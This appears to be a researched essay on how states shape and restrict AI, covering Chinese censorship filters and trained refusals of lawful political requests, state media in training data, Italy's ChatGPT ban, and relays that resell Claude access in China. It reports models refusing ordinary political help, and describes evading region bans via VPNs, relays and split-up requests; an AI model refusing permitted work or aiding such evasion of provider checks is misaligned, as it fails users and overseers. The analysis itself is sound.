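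The filters blocked questions much more consistently than answers. On every service except Baidu-Chat, if the input filter blocked a question once, it blocked it in all five runs. Four services blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", code for 4 June. Output filters blocked answers to 349 queries at least once, counting each service separately, but did so every time for only 29 of them. The same question could get a full answer on one attempt and an error message on the next.

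Ablove and colleagues themselves compare these filters to earlier internet censorship, tracing them back through keyword blocking on WeChat to the Great Firewall. They conclude that companies have reused dated methods that fit the new technology badly. A filter can read a user's question before the model starts responding, just as it would read a search query, because the question is fixed text. But the answer is different each time, and the company wants to show it as the model writes it, so in some cases users could watch a reply appear and then vanish.

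The censorship may be more consistent than these results suggest, since a run without an output block could still have produced an evasive answer or been blocked at an earlier stage. The researchers tested the services from their university and from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The services behaved much the same in all these places, but they may behave differently for users in mainland China.

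### Behaviour trained into the model

Yu's small test in 2024 gave an early sign that filters were only one of the controls on what Chinese models say. For three of the four models, she compared the Chinese service with a copy of the model on Hugging Face, a foreign site for sharing models, where the keyword filter did not apply. Alibaba's Qianwen hedged on the Chinese platform when asked about the right to mock political leaders, but defended that right on Hugging Face. DeepSeek gave the party's line on both, which suggests that its developers had trained the model to do so.

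DeepSeek's later model R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, so researchers could compare its reasoning with its answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that the authorities had suppressed. R1 returned an error message or a blank response for 12 topics. For another 72, or 11.1% of the total, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

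About seven topics in eight therefore got an answer that at least mentioned them, though even an answer made of official phrases would count. The researchers also had another DeepSeek model write answers from R1's reasoning and compared them with R1's own. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "objective" and, on specific events, "transparency". Because both models came from the same company, they may have left out some of the same things, which the comparison could miss.

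Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

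Pan and Xu's 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek isn't directly comparable with Qiu and colleagues' 12 refusals in 646, because the two studies asked different questions and defined refusal differently. Pan and Xu counted any reply that amounted to "sorry, I cannot answer". Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as refusals, so they would have counted a polite apology among the 72 answers that dropped the topic.

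Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than censorship. Refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and non-Chinese models. If Chinese training text alone caused the refusals, switching to English should have removed most of them. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, whereas models that were simply weaker or more cautious should have refused harmless questions as well. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate equally well.

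Heavy refusal in a country's own language also occurs outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates when asked about political figures in Russian. Some replies counted as refusals only because the model did not recognise the person.

### Changing one word in a request

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, show how fragile comparisons between countries can be. They first asked whether Chinese models were especially reluctant about political requests, rather than harmful requests in general. The extra gap for political requests was 18.4 percentage points, but shuffling the country labels among the eight models produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Leaving out two of the American models eliminated the gap.

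Their stronger experiment compared each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise other people, and whether the user supported the government. The share of requests that models refused in English was as follows:

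| Type of request | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |

Setting a request in China rather than elsewhere raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do the same for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27.1 points, compared with 15.0 for opposing the government. The models refused even requests to organise in support of the government 53.7% of the time. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left much criticism online but removed posts that could lead to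 collective action.

But the models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government but involved no organising. Three of the four models could tell criticism from organising almost perfectly when the researchers asked them to sort the requests, so the refusals did not come from an inability to tell the two apart.

In Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, but the effect of setting a request in China fell to roughly 20 points. This was partly because the models deflected more in Chinese, where 23% of political answers were vague or heavily qualified, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals narrowed the difference between the languages but did not eliminate it. The weaker effect in Chinese is hard to explain if the models simply protect the government from its own citizens, most of whom write in Chinese.

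The experiment shows that a request's setting changes how models answer. It cannot show that regulation is the reason, because all the Chinese models were developed under similar conditions. Their developers faced the 2023 rules, but they also used censored Chinese text, made their own guesses about commercial risk and borrowed from general safety training. Isolating the rules' effect would require similar Chinese companies that did not have to follow them. The American models are the closest comparison, and they also refused more when a request concerned China, by 22.9 points. Chinese law is unlikely to explain that increase. Subtracting it from the Chinese models' increase leaves about 39 points, which still combines the effect of regulation with other differences between the two groups.

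The results also don't reflect trained behaviour alone, because Liu and colleagues counted a platform's blocks as refusals, including a Qwen error message that Ablove and colleagues had traced to Qwen's service filter. Two open-weight models showed a smaller gap, 36.8% against 22.2%, but one of them was American.

### State media in the training data

A state can influence models it does not regulate through their training data. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long stretches of wording shared with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%, which is some 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned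 Chinese leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere before anyone collected it.

The team tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2, an American open-weight model, additional training on Chinese documents. One version was trained on news scripted by the government, another on other state-controlled news about similar events, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction, so some of the shift came from Chinese text in general and some from the scripting. The original model answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?",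 but the version trained on the most scripted news called China a democracy.

The 80% measures only how often the answers leaned further towards the government, not by how much. Llama 2's earlier training had also included little Chinese, which probably made it easier to influence than a large commercial model.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for traces of the same effect. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they chose the Chinese-prompt answer about half the time, as expected by chance. With AI models as judges, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude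 Opus. The results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

The researchers then studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. This is a correlation, and people writing in Chinese or Turkmen may differ from English writers for reasons other than state control. The experiment with added training makes it more plausible that state media is a cause, but nobody has a commercial model that never saw such text for comparison. The models in the paper are now old, though the researchers repeated the language and country comparisons on the newest models at publication.

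A firewall limits what people in China can reach, but it does not change the answer that an American chatbot gives to a Chinese speaker in Toronto. State media can change that answer, because it is plentiful and often free to read, and companies collect text wherever they find it. The effect on training data is a version of the flooding that Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the study, described in *Censored*. It falls well short of control, since Beijing cannot choose how ChatGPT answers a given question. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now pursue it deliberately.

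### Where the firewall comparison holds

The comparison with the firewall fits best in how the Chinese state delegates enforcement. It relies on AI developers much as it relies on telecoms carriers and social networks, setting the limits and punishing companies that fail to enforce them. This gives companies good reason to block too much, which Liu and colleagues offer as one possible explanation for the refusals of plain criticism. In a stranger case, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. This resembles the firewall's collateral damage, but it puts less pressure on the censor because a missing travel tip does little harm, whereas blocking a cloud provider hurts businesses that will complain.

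Neither system blocks everything. Output filters can let through an answer on one attempt and block it on another. Liu and colleagues describe trained refusals as friction because the refusals deter ordinary users more than determined ones.

The firewall's censorship is easier to see than a chatbot's. Anyone with a server in China can test whether a site is blocked, and researchers can count the posts that disappear from a social network. As Liu and colleagues point out, only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. Even that person may not recognise a vague or false answer as censorship. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, its users looked for ways to get back on, but someone who reads a chatbot's false claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist has no reason to look further.

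The restrictions can also spread abroad. A service filter applies only to the company's own chatbot, but restrictions trained into a model are present in every copy, including copies inside foreign products. Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. Liu and colleagues treat this spread as a possibility, since they could not separate the effects of a model's training from those of the filters around it. Other people can weaken or remove trained restrictions, so a state whose companies publish their models may spread its restrictions abroad without being able to keep them in place.

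## Can a state control who uses an AI model?

A government that cannot shape a foreign model's answers can try to keep its people from using the model. Italy did this for four weeks in 2023. The ban came suddenly, so researchers could compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries before and after it.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority moved against ChatGPT, arguing that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI then cut off users in Italy (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Code*). It restored access on 28 April, after answering the regulator's concerns. This was a region ban, an AI company's own refusal to serve users in certain countries, although here a regulator had forced it. Italy had no national firewall to detect people evading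 the ban, and a VPN was enough to get round it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with that of about 6,400 users in Austria and France. If the groups' output had followed similar trends before Italy banned ChatGPT, the ban probably caused any gap that opened afterwards. Their main finding was that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

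That figure covers only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and it measures whether they published a finished version of some software that day. About 2.4% of them did so on an average day. The ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that allows for a relative fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, nor did programmers without an affiliation.

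The study also looked for evasion, using other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the increase faded over the next three days. The number of people using Tor bridges, the unlisted entry servers to the Tor network, rose by about 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges so that ChatGPT would not recognise and refuse them. This is a poor explanation, because a bridge hides where a user enters Tor, while a website can detect only where the traffic leaves. The searches are better evidence that people wanted to get round the ban, though they don't show how many succeeded.

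A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers over four working days on each side of the ban and added Spain to the comparison. They no longer found a significant overall effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to do productive work on a given day during the ban's first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. The new version describes the evidence of evasion as "tentative".

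Bonabi and colleagues found almost the opposite when they followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, counting the projects they started, the code changes they made and the changes they proposed to others. The Italians' output fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ban and by 6.4% over its full length. The newest 25% of users produced 15.2% less during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended.

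Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short window in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, since software takes longer than four days to write. But their own estimate is larger for the first week than for the whole ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also used a different measure, mainly recording whether a programmer did any work of a given kind that day, so someone who made three changes instead of ten would look unaffected. Even this may not explain the gap, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they used counts. The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of an inexperienced programmer, which covered about half the sample in one study and a quarter in the other. The average effect was probably small, and its direction for beginners is unsettled.

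Neither team measured how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT, which a government trying to control access would want to know. Bonabi and colleagues assume that few people used VPNs in the first week, since there was little time to adopt them. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests otherwise.

A short ban in an open country is also weak evidence about the effects of a long ban in China. Nobody in Italy blocked VPNs or punished people for using them, and the people affected already used ChatGPT in their work. They resembled the Chinese Instagram users who rushed to get VPNs in 2014, a case that Kreitmeir and Raschky themselves cite. A government that keeps a ban for years can block ways around it while local companies build substitutes. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, so most people there did not lose a service they were already using.

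### American models in China

People in China who want to use an American model face barriers from both sides. The Great Firewall restricts access to foreign services, and the leading American companies refuse Chinese customers. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks the companies are more serious about blocking access, and reports that the Chinese government is not especially motivated to keep its developers away from advanced American models (ChinaTalk, 2026).

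Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has tightened its region ban. It already asked users for a phone number and an overseas payment card. In September 2025 it barred any organisation more than half owned by companies based in unsupported countries, wherever that organisation operates. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian could still reach Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering the identity check.

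Many people instead buy access from an AI relay, an intermediary that resells access to a model and hides users' identities and locations from the provider. Relays resemble airports, the black-market proxy services that get people past the firewall. Both sell to the general public and take WeChat Pay or Alipay. But a relay operator can read every question and answer, while an airport mostly carries traffic that the user's browser and the website have already encrypted.

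Relays typically charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic's official price, according to Qian. Despite the ban, a programmer in Shanghai may pay less for Claude than one in San Francisco. Operators keep prices down by splitting subscriptions among many customers and exploiting discounts, and some use accounts bought with stolen cards.

A relay operator can sell access to an expensive model and secretly supply a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by CISPA, a German research centre, in which a service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored 84%. Chinese developers also told Qian that some operators make their real profit by selling customers' conversations, perhaps as training data for other models, but she could not verify this. Distrust is therefore a bigger remaining obstacle to using relays than price.

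A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, argues that this competition also lowers the price of Chinese models. It calls the result "the natural endgame" of AI bans on China. That verdict on the bans goes too far, because we can't infer from cheap relays how many more people and companies would use American models if they could buy them openly.

### Enforcement by Chinese authorities

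Relay operators also risk being detained by the Chinese police. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator who uses the name Guapi announced that his relay was closing. According to his own post, police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and he was out on bail and expected to be convicted. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (China Newsweek, 2026) reports that the news alarmed others in the trade and that at least one relay closed in a hurry.

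A lawyer told the magazine that breaking through a foreign platform's access controls may be a crime under Chinese law. If prosecutors take that view, Chinese police could help an American company enforce its region ban against Chinese customers. The legal risk is also changing the market. Another operator said his supplier now accepted only resellers with the proper business licences.

On 8 June China's Ministry of State Security issued a public warning about relay services for foreign AI models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports the ministry's concerns about privacy leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad. According to the state broadcaster's account, *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026), the ministry acknowledged that one convenience of relays was getting users past limits on network access and official authorisation. It advised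 people to choose authorised platforms and remove sensitive material before using a relay, but it did not issue a general order to stop using foreign models.

The ministry seems to have worried less about a programmer in Hangzhou reading Claude's answers than about that programmer sending company secrets abroad. A September report fits this interpretation. In *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, Stan (2026) writes that China's regulator was investigating the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. These cases concern data leaving the country, whereas the firewall's operators mostly try to control what comes in.

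### Counting the relays

Team Cymru, an American company that sells security services, published the best available count of relays in September 2026. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in an eight-day scan of the internet, and the total later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so none could shut down most of the market on its own.

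These server counts are weak evidence of the number of customers, because one business may run many servers and some developers run a relay only for themselves. The rise from 10,867 to 80,000 may also reflect further searching as much as market growth.

The researchers looked more closely at 304 relays in one cluster. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them over eight days in late August, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. It could also come from ordinary programming, in which a tool may send a model many pages of code and get back a few changed lines. The researchers could not see the prompts or answers, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

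The trade was still visible in October. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a rapidly growing market. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant's account that six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sold access to Claude.

Qian compares AI companies' restrictions to the firewall. She says the firewall turned VPNs into a thriving business, and the restrictions have likewise created a market for people who can get round them. She concludes that blocking access "rarely stops determined users". The evidence from relays supports this, but the firewall's history shows that such a barrier can still keep out most other people. Nobody knows what share of potential users in China the region bans deter.

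### Models that anyone can download

Unlike a relay, an open-weight model does not depend on an account that the provider can close. Once somebody has downloaded the trained parameters, the model can run without contacting its developer again, so a censor has no connection to cut. Anyone with a copy can make more, so taking down the original page does not remove the model from circulation. This is the main argument that publishing a model ends control over it.

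The publication of open models also limits how long a ban on closed models can keep a given level of ability from people. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of about four months between closed and open models for 2026. If that continues, people shut out of a closed model could soon download an open one of similar ability.

Even so, many Chinese programmers buy Claude from relays when they could legally use a strong Chinese model. Jiang attributes this demand to American models' stronger coding abilities. A gap of a few months on benchmarks can evidently matter to people who use these models for work, so restricting a closed model still denies them something.

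States also keep some control over models that anyone can download, because most people cannot run the largest ones at home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most users therefore rely on a company that hosts the model. A government can order that company to remove the model or filter its answers. It can also restrict sales of the necessary chips and ban businesses or public bodies from using particular models. These measures work less well on small models, which need no special hardware.

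Chinese regulation already concentrates on public deployment, which may help explain why Beijing can tolerate Chinese companies publishing their models. The authorities can let Moonshot release Kimi's parameters and still supervise the chatbots that most people in China use. Enforcement is uneven. Qian notes that some small businesses skip registration without punishment, and that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. The big services matter most to a government mainly concerned with what the public reads.

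American officials have a different worry, distillation, which links relays to open-weight models. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and three US security agencies issued a similar warning in September. Qian objects that the officials mistake a large consumer market for an operation built by a few laboratories. Both accounts could be partly right, since a laboratory can buy from the same relays as everyone else, or buy the conversations that relay operators have stored.

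If distillation works well enough, a region ban can fail even if it keeps out nearly everyone. One laboratory could collect enough of the banned model's answers to train its own model and then publish it. People the ban had blocked could then download a model with some of the original's abilities.

### Limiting use and preventing it

How much evasion matters depends on the purpose of the restriction. Italy's regulator wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data. It lifted the ban once OpenAI had responded, and the Italians who used VPNs to get around the ban in April did not affect that result. A government that wants most citizens to use approved chatbots can tolerate some evasion, as China's has with the web. But if the aim is to stop anybody from using a model to build a weapon, even one case of evasion may be too many.

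A barrier can prevent most use of a model and still fail to stop a determined person. Suppose each attempt to get past it has a 1% chance of working. If a million people try once and give up, about 10,000 get through, so the barrier cuts use by 99%. But someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and this can make matters worse for the censor, because a person who finds a way through can sell it to others, as relay operators do.

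Qian applies this argument to terrorism. A terrorist could plausibly hide behind a relay in the same way as a Chinese programmer, and the provider would see only the relay's address. If the provider closed the account, the relay's operator could switch to another. Somebody could also spread a dangerous project over several accounts so that each request looked harmless.

Qian overstates the loss of control in arguing that the relay operator, not the provider, controls how the model runs for these users. When a relay passes a request to the real Claude, the model still runs under Anthropic's control, and Anthropic can refuse a dangerous request without knowing who sent it. But the relay prevents Anthropic from linking requests to a person and keeping that person out. With a downloaded model, the developer can neither keep a person out nor check the requests.
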